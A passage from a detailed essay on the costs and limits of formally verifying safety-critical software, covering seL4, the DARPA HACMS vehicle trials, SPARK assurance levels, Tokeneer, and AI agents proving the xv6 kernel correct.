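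Keles wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and instead name the property they have proved and what the proof assumes. The phrase did little harm when verified systems were rare, he argues, because experts reviewed seL4 and CompCert closely, and other teams built on them and found their faults. He guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than experts can review. He also thinks that some software, such as a user interface, has no single standard of correctness to prove, whereas a database has a clear job.

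Part of what De Millo and colleagues said about readers still applies to machine-checked proofs. Nobody needs to read the proof, but people need to read, discuss and use the specification before anyone should trust it.

Keles' advice applies to legislation. If a statute required "formally verified" braking software, a maker could comply by proving only that the software never divides by zero. The statute, or a standard under it, would have to list the properties to be proved. One might be that the brakes engage within a stated time of the driver pressing the pedal, provided the sensors work. Huang and colleagues are similarly careful, and never describe a system in their survey as "bug-free".

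### Four problems of scale

Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before he moved to fuzzing, which tests programs on large numbers of random inputs. He blames the limited use of formal methods on four problems of scale.

One objection to requiring proof is that proofs are long. CompCert has more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler, and someone writing a proof never knows how close they are to finishing. Automatic tools also have limits. Model checkers struggle because the number of states they must check grows rapidly, and tools that rely on solvers are unstable, so renaming a variable can make a working proof fail. Engineers on a verified authorisation system at Amazon reported that this instability grew with the code until it delayed releases.

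Researchers often design a proof method for a small, tidy language, but production code is full of macros, inline assembly and old libraries that a tool must also handle. A team also has to master the method and divide the work, which is hard when a small change in the code can require a large change in the proof. This is worst for companies that release software in small, frequent steps.

Donaldson thinks AI helps a great deal with writing proofs, makes tools cheaper to build, and lets people with less training do useful work. He is less hopeful about automatic search, because a language model cannot reduce the number of states a system has. Still, he is optimistic enough to have returned to large-scale verification, with a project to prove properties of the software that serves AI models to users. If he is right, the objection that proofs are too long for anyone to write will soon be much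 weaker, but he too accepts that the objection about specifications will remain.

### What else the money could buy

Even if proofs work and a maker can afford one, spending the same money on testing, hazard analysis (a systematic search for the ways a product could hurt someone) or user training might save more lives. A measure that prevents every death from a rare cause may save fewer lives than one that prevents a modest share of deaths from a common cause.

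If the "several thousand" deaths in MacKenzie's count, as Hoare reports it, means 3,000, perfect code would have prevented about ten of them. A measure that prevented 1% of the rest would have saved about thirty people. Hoare also thought that extra effort helps most at the start of a project, when a team studies what the customer needs and where the product will operate. He wrote that most projects that fail have begun to fail by then. A proof can help at that stage if writing the specification forces the team to ask the right questions, but the team could write the specification without the proof.

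Donaldson's career provides some evidence for testing. He and his collaborators spent years on GPUVerify, a tool that proves graphics-processor programs are free of one kind of timing error, and found several real errors with it. Then an undergraduate in his group built a tool that randomly tested the compilers for such programs and found more than 50 bugs. The comparison is loose because the two tools examined different software, and Dijkstra's objection that testing can reveal bugs but never show their absence still applies.

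The study by Fonseca and colleagues cannot show that proof is the best use of a safety budget. In a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) complained that it compared verified systems with unverified ones in general. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for given resources. A fair test would have two teams build the same product on the same budget with different techniques, then compare the results.

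Supporters of a requirement have three replies to the opportunity cost argument. Testing has diminishing returns, as Littlewood and Strigini found, so a maker that already tests heavily may gain little from testing more. One proof of a dose check protects patients on every pump that runs the same code, while each new nurse has to be trained. And a regulator can't move a company's money from proofs to training. If the law spares a carmaker the cost of a proof, the carmaker may keep the money. A government persuaded by the argument would therefore have to require the better measure, not just decline to require proof.

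## The case for proving only the critical parts

Many engineers who use formal verification would prove only a small part of a product's software and use cheaper methods for the rest. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists "Don't verify all code" among the lessons of a US military research programme. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) argue in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* that a system of a million lines can be built on a few tens of thousands of verified ones. They worked for a defence contractor and for the laboratory that built the seL4 kernel, so they had a vested interest in the idea.

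A small core is cheaper to verify than a whole system. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, reports in *seL4* (2026) that verification work grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work. Splitting it into ten equal modules would at best cut that work to a tenth, and only if the modules barely depend on each other.

A small proved core is useful only if the unproved code cannot interfere with it. Fisher and colleagues describe how researchers took over a car in 2011 with a doctored song, which played normally on a PC but ran the attackers' code on the car's CD player. Because the car's computers could all send messages to one another, the CD player's software was as critical as the software that controlled the brakes.

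### How a verified kernel contains unproved code

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and separates programs from one another. In Linux it also includes device drivers, file systems and network code, and a mistake in any of these can corrupt everything else. A microkernel includes only the essential functions and runs the other services as ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code.

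Suppose an infusion pump runs its dose check, display and network connection as three programs on seL4. Each program has its own address space. Whenever a program reads or writes memory, the processor looks up the address in a table that the kernel controls. The network program's table has no entry for the dose check's memory, so if it tries to write there, the processor blocks the attempt and hands control to the kernel. (A network card can write to memory directly, so the pump also needs hardware that limits where devices may write.)

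The programs still have to communicate. On seL4, a program can use a message channel only if it holds a capability, a record that identifies the channel and what the program may do with it. The network program might hold only one capability, which lets it send orders to the dose check. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory, where programs cannot forge them, and checks them at every request.

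An attacker who takes over the network program still cannot change the 5,000-unit limit or switch off the alarm. The attacker can send false orders, so the dose check must be able to reject them. If the network program crashes, the dose check keeps running.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two theorems behind this containment: no program ever gains more authority than a written policy allows, and no program can change data unless the policy permits it. Both hold even for malicious programs, so nobody has to examine the network code before trusting the dose limit.

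The theorems assume that the system starts with the right permissions. Even a drone's software can have tens of thousands of capabilities and other kernel objects, and one wrong permission could let an attacker through. seL4's developers therefore built a tool that generates the permissions from a diagram of programs and channels. The tool also generates a proof that the permissions match the diagram.

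### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach from 2012 to 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the first vehicles were a quadcopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, a border-patrol robot and an American car. Professional attackers had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and their source code, and found serious flaws in every vehicle. They hijacked the quadcopter in flight and, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), broke into the helicopter's software within an hour.

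The helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera, ran 87,000 lines of code on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it onto seL4 inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), but this step alone did not make it safer. They then split the software into compartments and rewrote the communication and encryption code in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux. The separate flight computer kept its unverified commercial operating system because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Ivory does not guarantee that a program does what it is meant to do, so much of the rebuilt code had no full proof either.

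In a later round, the attackers again had six weeks and the source code, and DARPA also gave them administrator control of the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken in. They destroyed the quadcopter's camera application in flight but could not escape the compartment or disrupt the flight. In February 2017, they attacked the helicopter through its camera software and an infected USB stick while it was flying with a safety pilot aboard. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter kept flying safely. The rules excluded radio jamming and attacks on the hardware.

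*The Fracture Project* (2017), by the attackers at Draper Laboratory, credits the vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security" against many kinds of attack but reports that vulnerabilities remained. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in because the specification did not match its designers' intent. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Cofer and colleagues quote the attackers as finding no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the verified components, so the proofs held even though the specifications were a weak point.

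HACMS is strong evidence that isolation can stop intruders, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent accidents, because a vehicle can do the wrong thing even when every program stays in its compartment.

### Evidence for each claim, and proof in steps

The 2007 National Research Council report proposes treating software as "guilty until proven innocent", with the burden of proof on the developer. It doesn't prescribe a method, because its committee found too little data to show that any method reliably works. Instead, the developer would submit a dependability case, an evidence-based argument that the product has its claimed properties.

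These properties belong to the physical world. The pump's maker would have to claim that the patient never receives more than 5,000 units, and a proof of the dose check supports only part of that claim. The maker would also need to measure the flow sensor's accuracy and estimate how often nurses misread the display. The committee wanted extensive testing even of software proved correct.

The committee expected convincing evidence to be affordable only for small components, so it advised designers to make one component, or at most a few, responsible for each critical property. This fits its finding that formal methods had worked only on small and medium-sized systems. But leaving the method open means someone has to judge each case, and a regulator without experts may accept a weak case.

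Developers can also choose how much to prove about each component. AdaCore's *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK*, written with the defence company Thales, describes five levels of assurance, each with more benefit and more cost than the one before. Here they are, applied to the pump:

| Level | What the developer establishes | Example in the pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK language | No features that defeat analysis |
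| Bronze | Data are initialised and flow as intended | The program never uses a rate before setting it |
| Silver | No run-time errors | The multiplication cannot overflow |
| Gold | Key properties hold | The pump never accepts more than 5,000 units |
| Platinum | Full functional correctness | The pump also accepts every order it should |

AdaCore recommends Bronze for as much of the code as possible. The levels have been used on real projects. *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* (2017) lists a British air-traffic control system at Silver and work on the C-130J transport aircraft at both Bronze and Gold. Proof can also replace some review work. Some review items in NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* do not apply to code proved to Platinum.

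### A verified kernel in production cars

Heiser argues that safety-critical products should start with a verified kernel, because a computer can be only as reliable as its operating system. By a common rule of thumb, code has one to three bugs per thousand lines, so an unproved kernel of seL4's size would have between 10 and 36. Heiser estimates that mainstream systems have thousands, but one bug may be enough for an attacker. He notes that three commercial microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities.

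The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024. Heiser gives no figures on whether these cars fail less often, and proving the kernel correct does not prove the braking software correct. He admits that seL4 is hard to use because it comes without drivers, networking or a file system. Most successful products that use it have involved seL4's creators or several graduates of his university.

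Heiser's group has responded with LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from small, separate modules. A second-year student wrote one of its network drivers in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux equivalent. Early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify such modules one at a time, because the kernel enforces the boundaries between them. Heiser expects the verification to finish in 2027.

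### Wrong answers and late ones

Isolation does not correct errors inside a component. If the pump's original 16-bit dose check runs in its own compartment on seL4, it still accepts the order for 70,000 units, and the kernel delivers that decision unaltered to the program that runs the motor. A crash that stays inside the braking program's compartment may still leave the car without brakes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the approach suits properties that separating components can enforce, and brings diminishing returns when safety depends on large trusted components.

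Supporters can reply that the dose calculation is critical, so the maker should prove it correct too. For the pump, this adds a few lines of code to the proof. For a car that decides when to brake, the critical part includes learned software that recognises what is ahead, which nobody knows how to specify. Proving only the critical parts therefore costs least for products whose dangerous decisions fit into a small program.

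Isolation also has to prevent one program from taking processor time that another needs. Suppose, following an example of Heiser's, that a control program needs 20 milliseconds of processing in every 100. Giving it absolute priority could make the computer lose network messages, so the network driver must be able to interrupt it. If the driver may use at most 2 microseconds in every 10, the control program keeps at least 80% of the processor and finishes within 25 milliseconds. Without such a limit, a faulty driver could delay a program that controls the brakes without touching its memory. A version of seL4 enforces these limits, but Heiser doesn't expect it to be verified until 2027.

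The current proofs also cover only one processor core, while many car computers have several. Programs on different cores share memory, so one can slow another down. The proofs also assume that the hardware is correct. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses parts of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring parts, which may belong to another program. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues reply that testing relies on assumptions as well, since testers rarely work on the final product under real operating conditions. Designers can avoid much of the problem by running critical functions on a separate computer, as the HACMS aircraft did for flight control, but each extra computer makes the product more expensive.

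### Simple monitors over complex controllers

Another way to guard against wrong answers is to leave the complex controller unproved and prove a small monitor that can overrule it. The HACMS helicopter had a monitor that kept it inside a permitted area regardless of commands from its other software. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the monitor functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. DARPA (2020) describes a related test with an aircraft that had a learned component. When the component misbehaved, the monitoring tools stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

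The monitor is easier to specify than the controller because it only has to recognise a dangerous action, not find the best one. However, its proof still depends on a model of the physical world. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and, in the model, braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 25 metres, so the monitor brakes 25 metres before an obstacle. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, even though the program met its specification. The HACMS ground vehicle that hit obstacles had a similar flaw in its braking model.

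A monitor also catches only errors that cross its limit. If the controller orders 4,000 units for a patient who needs 400, a monitor with a limit of 5,000 lets the order through. A lower limit would catch more errors but also block more orders that a doctor intended.

The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, and a pump that delivers a painkiller can usually stop. But stopping a pump that delivers a drug to maintain blood pressure may kill the patient. Its monitor would have to choose a safe dose, and proving that it chooses correctly requires much of the medical specification that the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

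## The cost of proofs written by people

Until AI systems could write proofs, people wrote them, and few projects recorded how long it took. The best records come from seL4, the microkernel in NIO's cars and Boeing's test helicopter. Its developers proved its C code correct in the proof assistant Isabelle between 2005 and 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account. Other publications give different totals, and Toby (2015), a member of the team, told the project's mailing list to treat the 2014 paper as the authority.

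### Four descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at four levels of detail and proved that each level agrees with the one above it. The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, shows how the levels differ:

- The abstract specification describes what the kernel does. Here the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run.
- The executable specification describes how the kernel does it. The scheduler keeps queues of programs, and those with equal priority take turns.
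- The C code builds the queues out of pointers and arrays.
- The binary is what the processor runs after a compiler has translated the C code.

One level "refines" the level above if it can do only what the level above allows. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids. Refinement also means later proofs take less work. The team needed only 7.4 person-months to prove that programs cannot change data without permission, because they could prove it about the abstract specification. They estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as much work.

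The team spent 80% of the effort of connecting the two specifications on invariants, which are facts that must hold after every operation. For example, if the kernel keeps waiting programs in a two-way linked list, every backward link must point to the right entry. The team had to check this for the whole kernel, because a stray write anywhere could damage the list.

The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct. The team later spent about two more person-years building a largely automatic tool that compares each compiled function with its C source.

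seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of them and left out the code that starts the kernel. It ran to about 200,000 lines, which would make a stack of paper half a metre high, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. Heiser objects in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that this total includes proofs generated by tools. People wrote about 165,000 lines.

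### Why the totals run from 20 to 25 person-years

The 2014 paper divides the work as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Designing, documenting, coding and testing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building reusable tools and proof libraries | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
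| **Total** | **22.7** |

The commonly cited figure of 20 person-years covers the proof and its tools but not the kernel itself. The figure of 11 covers only the two refinement proofs. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives the highest figure, 25, which also includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. None of these totals includes the later proofs about security, the compiled code, a faster route for messages and the set-up of permissions. Those took another 8.5 person-years, which brings the sum to about 31.

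How much more a proved kernel costs than an ordinary one depends on the comparison. Proving seL4 took nine times as much work as writing it. However, its developers wrote the kernel unusually fast, and a standard estimating tool predicts that a conventional team would need four person-years. The whole project took five to six times that effort. Another research group spent about six person-years on Pistachio, a similar unproved kernel. Heiser's 2016 blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* puts seL4's cost at only two to three times Pistachio's, but leaves out the nine person-years spent on tools.

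Toby said that a much higher figure, 25 times, came from a comparison with a simple teaching kernel, which might take one person-year. He thought comparing verified software with very low-quality software was meaningless.

The tools are reusable, so a second project should take less work. The team estimated that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years including its proof, about twice the estimate for conventional development. A carmaker's first attempt would probably need more, because the team already knew how to do such a proof.

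### From $127 to $1,000 a line

Published costs per line of seL4 vary even more than the person-years:

| Source | Work counted | Person-years | Cost per line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klein | Everything, including abandoned work | 25 | $700 |
| Klein | Proof of the kernel only | 12 | under $350 |
| Klein | Estimate for a repeat by the same team | 8 to 10 | about $230 |
| Klein and colleagues, 2014 | Kernel, proof and tools | 22.7 | $362 |
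| Klein and colleagues, 2014 | Estimate for a new kernel and its proof | 8 | $127 |

The totals of 25 and 22.7 person-years differ by about a tenth, but the costs per line differ by almost half, mostly because of the price of labour. Multiplying each cost per line by 8,700 lines and dividing by the person-years gives about $240,000 per person-year for Klein's paper and about $139,000 for the 2014 paper. At the lower price, the kernel and its proof cost about $220 a line without the tools. Heiser's 2016 post gives "less than $400" a line as the cost without tools, but the $362 in the 2014 paper includes them.

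seL4's developers compare these costs with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for security certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria. This is an international standard with seven levels, and even level 7 doesn't require a proof about the code itself. On this comparison a full proof costs about a third as much as a weaker guarantee.

The rule of thumb of $1,000 a line rests on thin evidence. Klein cites Hart (2004) for it. *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World* has one sentence on the cost, which says that validating a microkernel for flight safety and high-grade security can "approach $1000 per line of code". Hart worked for Green Hills Software, which sold a microkernel called INTEGRITY, and he was arguing that Linux was too large to validate, so a high figure helped his case. The cost of certification also includes audits, documents and independent tests that seL4's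 $362 a line does not cover, and Klein admits that the comparison is "not entirely fair". The comparison shows that proof was affordable for makers who already paid for the highest grades of assurance, but most makers of cars and medical devices have never paid $1,000 a line.

Tests and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof reached it, and the proof found 144 more. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The team also traced about 250 changes in the specifications to mistakes in the design. Together, the 144 bugs and these changes average about 36 faults for each of the 11 person-years of proof. An ordinary team would have found some of these faults later anyway, but nobody measured what that would have cost.

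### Repairing the proof after a change

The effort the seL4 team needed to repair the proof depended more on how many invariants their changes affected than on how many lines they changed.

| Change | Work to build it | Work to repair the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that runs a short series of existing ones | 1 day | About a week |
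| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5 to 2 years |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 year |

The person-year of re-verification that Donaldson cites was spent on reply capabilities, permissions that let a program answer a message once. The kernel creates this permission when a message arrives and deletes it right after the reply. Earlier proofs had relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under strict conditions. The team had to prove that those conditions also held in many new places, but in some places they didn't. Repairing the proofs took 17% of the original proof effort.

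These costs also affect which improvements a team makes. By 2014 the fastest unverified version of seL4 delivered a message in 188 processor cycles and the verified version in 227. The developers saw no reason they couldn't prove the faster code correct, but doubted that each small gain would be worth the work. A carmaker legally required to prove its software correct would face the same choice with every update, including updates that make the car safer.

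Once code is proved correct, the team no longer has to fix bugs in it, and fixing bugs takes up much of the work on ordinary software. A fair comparison would count the work on both the proof and the bug fixes over the product's whole life. Heiser notes that the figure of six person-years for Pistachio leaves out later work on finding bugs.

### How proofs grow

Heiser's rule that verification work grows with the square of the specification's length is based on a study of existing proofs. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found that a proof's length grows roughly with the square of the length of its statement. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* gives the sample size as 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof. The lemmas came from seL4 and a public archive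 of Isabelle proofs.

Proof effort could plausibly grow with the square of a kernel's size because the team must check each operation against each invariant. If a kernel has twice as many operations and twice as many invariants, the team has four times as many combinations to check.

In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues connect this result to cost. In seL4, code length was roughly proportional to specification length, and labour to proof length. Combined with the earlier result, these relationships suggest that the work grows with the square of the program's size. But they rest on different measurements of the same project, and the researchers don't claim to be able to predict costs. The quadratic relationship also fitted well only after they ignored details in each statement that its proof never used. A later study of the whole archive found a good fit in only about 50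 of 200 entries, though proofs about software were prominent among those 50.

Heiser's figures for four verified systems show how rough the rule is:

| System | Who or what found the proof | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | People | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 |
| CertiKOS | People | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 |
| SeKVM | People | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 |
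| Ironclad | Mostly automatic solvers | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 |

seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, so the rule predicts a proof about 8 times as long, and the actual proof is 7 times as long. CertiKOS breaks the rule, with a shorter specification than SeKVM and four times as much proof.

Researchers often quote the number of lines of proof per line of code, which is about 19 for seL4 and 5 for Ironclad. Heiser considers this ratio meaningless. He gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. If its specification requires only that the result be in order and as long as the original, a function that ignores the numbers in the list and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, would pass. A better specification also requires the result to contain the same numbers, each as often as before. Proving that takes much more work for the same code. A low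 ratio can therefore mean that a team has good tools or that it proved very little.

### A compiler, a mail guard and a door lock

The proof of CompCert, a C compiler, took less work than seL4's. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, reports 50,000 lines of Rocq, including the compiler itself, and four person-years of work. That is 12,500 lines per person-year, close to the 15,000 per person-year that seL4's team wrote for the two refinement proofs. CompCert needed less proof partly because a compiler translates a program in a series of passes. A team can prove each pass correct separately, whereas almost every part of a microkernel depends on the others.

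Getting a regulator to accept a proof takes work beyond proving the program. CompCert's developers announced only in March 2026 that the compiler had earned certification credit for critical software on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners. They called the qualification "a huge effort".

The Standard Mail Guard, a US government project, checked messages passing between networks with different levels of secrecy. It grew out of a secure operating system called LOCK. The team worked under government rules that required formal specifications and proofs, and it recorded its hours from 1987 to 1992. The specifications and proofs added about 58% to the development cost of the security-critical software. This was cheaper than seL4's proof because the machine-checked proofs covered only a specification, and people then argued that the code matched it.

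The formal work found 68% of the security flaws that the team detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. But in the finished mail guard, only 14% of all detected flaws were of a kind that formal work could find. The extra money was much more useful in the security core than in the rest of the product, which supports the case for proving only the critical parts.

Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room, cost far less. The US National Security Agency commissioned it to test whether a rigorous method could be affordable. The contractor, Praxis, wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the code in SPARK. Three people working part-time wrote 9,939 lines in 260 person-days, or about 2,100 hours. They averaged 38 lines a day over the whole project, though AdaCore puts the figure for the coding phase at 203 lines a day. At the labour costs in the 2014 seL4 paper, Tokeneer's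 core would have cost about $17 a line.

Praxis Critical Systems' *Security by Construction Engineering Software to Exceed EAL5* (2004) also reports that the team wrote the project's supporting software, which did not have to meet the same security grade, at 88 lines a day. The rigorous method therefore took a little over twice as long per line, though the core was probably harder to write in any case.

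Independent testers found no faults in the core's code, only two omissions in the user manual. AdaCore later counted four defects discovered since delivery, or 0.4 per thousand lines, compared with the usual one to three. The company that built the core had earlier built MULTOS CA, which supports the security of smart cards. Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006) reports that MULTOS CA had 0.04 defects per thousand lines and was written at 28 lines a day.

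Tokeneer's low cost needs two qualifications. Its developers proved only selected properties and relied on review and testing for the rest, so Tokeneer has no full proof of functional correctness, as seL4 does. The code is also repetitive. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) criticises a passage that writes out each log file's name separately, so that moving the files would require the same change 17 times. Such lines are quick to write and raise the number of lines produced per day.

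Tokeneer is a better guide than seL4 to what it might cost an infusion-pump maker to prove a few safety properties. At Tokeneer's rate, a 1,000-line dose-control program would take about 26 person-days to develop. At the rate of seL4's two refinement proofs, the proof alone would take more than a person-year.

### Whether rigour can pay for itself

Some engineers argue that careful development costs nothing extra because it avoids so much rework. *The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) describes a calculation by Oddur Benediktsson using the safety standard IEC 61508, which grades software by the harm its failure could do. Benediktsson estimated that software whose failure could kill one person takes about 1.7 times as much effort as ordinary software, and that a company with very well-organised development needs only about half the usual time. He concluded from these estimates that a well-organised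 company can write life-critical software for no more than a disorganised one spends on ordinary software.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it comes from a standard cost model rather than from measured projects. It also compares a good company with a bad one. Ganssle says a dysfunctional company could improve its organisation and produce the same poor software for half the price. Within any one company, life-critical software would still cost 1.7 times as much.

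Benediktsson's calculation is also about management, so it gives a reason to organise development well but doesn't show that a mathematical proof pays for itself. The standard only recommends formal methods at the grade in question, and strongly recommends them only where a failure could kill several people.

The evidence for modest proofs in SPARK is better. Lockheed did not originally use proof on the SPARK code of its C-130J transport aircraft. When engineers later applied it, proof cost less than the other kinds of static analysis performed on the code. That makes proof cheap compared with other thorough analysis, but it would still be an added expense for a company that does little analysis.

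### Why nobody proved Linux

Mainstream kernels have tens of millions of lines. At seL4's $362 a line, a kernel of 30 million lines would cost about $11 billion and take 78,000 person-years. That is too much for almost any company, but conceivable for a few governments.

The multiplication is valid only if the large kernel divides into about 3,400 independent pieces, each as hard to prove as seL4. But in a conventional kernel, an error in one piece can break an invariant in another. If the work grew with the square of the kernel's size, the proof would take about 130 million person-years and cost $18 trillion. That figure is also unreliable, because it extrapolates from thousands of lines to millions. The true cost probably lies between the two estimates, but that range is too wide to plan with.

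The calculation also includes code that most computers never use. Much of Linux consists of drivers for devices that a given computer doesn't have. Hart estimated that even a small Linux kernel for embedded devices has hundreds of thousands of lines. At seL4's cost per line, 300,000 lines would cost about $110 million, while under the square rule the proof alone would cost about $1.8 billion.

Even these sums would be enough only if the code were as suitable for proof as seL4's. seL4's developers designed the kernel and the proof together. They verified a version for one processor core, switched off interrupts during most kernel operations and banned several common features of C. Linux's developers did none of this, so a team would have to rewrite much of the code before proving it correct. The team would also have to specify everything Linux is supposed to do, then update the proof as thousands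 of people change the kernel every year.

Earlier researchers had simplified their kernels more drastically. In the 1970s a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about its code. Their simplifications made the kernel about ten times slower. seL4 was the first kernel to combine a full proof with competitive speed, which it achieved by leaving out most of what an ordinary kernel does.

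Klein thought that within a few years people might be able to prove the correctness of well-structured programs with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but that systems with millions of lines, including those in cars, would stay out of reach. A German project called Verisoft XT tried to prove the full correctness of Hyper-V, the Microsoft program that runs several operating systems on one computer. The researchers gave up on the full proof and demonstrated some of their techniques on a small, idealised version.

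## The cost of proofs written by AI

AI systems can now do most of the work that made seL4's proof expensive. Language models make mistakes and sometimes invent things, but a proof checker rejects any proof with a false step. Kleppmann (2025) concluded in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for such models, because it does not matter if they write nonsense and have to try again.

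People still have to read the theorem and everything it assumes. Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, proves that an infusion pump never accepts an order above 5,000 units. Somebody needs to check that the limit in the theorem is 5,000 and not 50,000, and that the agent did not assume that nurses never enter a rate above 250.

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes a method that treats an AI agent as an unreliable programmer. The agent writes SPARK code and the conditions it must meet, and an automatic prover tries to prove that it meets them. If the prover fails, the agent gets an error message, often with an input that breaks the code, and tries again. The code must also pass tests for faults that the proof doesn't cover. These tests compare the code's answers with published ones, check that it can exchange messages with other programs that use the same protocol,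 and measure whether its running time reveals secrets.

### A teaching kernel proved in 102 days

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of what such a proof costs. The two MIT researchers verified xv6, a small operating system that students modify in laboratory exercises, using agents running Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, fewer than seL4's, but it also includes a file system and a disk driver, and it runs on several processor cores at once, which seL4's current proofs do not cover. The agents wrote the proof in Rocq. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method.

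The main theorem describes what appears on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the computer may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. To guarantee this, the kernel has to load the right program, protect its memory from other programs and handle every interrupt correctly. The theorem also covers power failures and several other commands. If a user saves a word in a file and restarts the computer, reading the file must print that word. The proof covers the compiled kernel running on a published model of the RISC-V processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

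However, the theorem only restricts what the computer may print, so a kernel that froze at start-up and printed nothing would satisfy it. An infusion pump whose kernel had only this guarantee might never sound its alarm. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested that xv6 responds but did not prove it. The theorem also doesn't rule out leaks of information from one program to another. The kernel still halts on purpose if it runs out of space for its records of files in use. The proof assumes that one processor core's changes to memory reach the others in a more orderly way than the RISC-V standard requires, so it may not hold on every RISC-V chip.

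The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in grep, a program that searches text. One kernel bug resembled the pump's overflow. xv6 counts how many names each file has, and if a file had enough names, the count wrapped round to a negative number. Deleting a name then made the kernel halt. Another bug could make the processor run instructions left over from an earlier program. xv6's developers had missed a third because they had tested the kernel only on an emulator, which switches on a memory feature that the RISC-V standard leaves off.

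The proof also helped with repairs. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich worried that one of their file system fixes might do this, and they added the fix to the public version of xv6 only after proving the repaired kernel correct.

### What the two researchers did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 instructions to the agents, about 160,000 words. Half were 13 words or shorter, such as a request to finish one function's proof. The longer ones told agents which abstractions to use, because agents were bad at finding them. When agents first tried to verify the file system, they described every function in terms of the bytes on the disk, and the specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The agents could finish the proofs after the researchers made them define what a file and a directory were.

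Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to a proof. The researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. The researchers blamed their own incomplete understanding of the problem as much as the agent. But failed attempts were cheap enough to be useful. When the researchers were unsure of a specification, they had an agent try to prove it and learned from where the proof failed.

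Agents could also review each other's plans. One agent had been stuck for about two days on the part of the file system that keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. The researchers asked two other agents to criticise its design, and the three exchanged about ten revisions in a few hours. The first agent then completed the proof in about two hours.

### Comparison with seL4

If both researchers had worked all 102 days, they would have spent 204 person-days, or about 0.56 person-years. The table compares this with the work on seL4's specifications, proofs and tools, excluding the work of writing the kernel.

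| | seL4 | xv6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code proved | 7,500 | 6,657 |
| Lines of proof, excluding generated ones | 165,000 | 1.27 million |
| Person-years | 20.5 | 0.56 at most |
| Person-days per thousand lines of code, counting 365 days a year | about 1,000 | about 31 |

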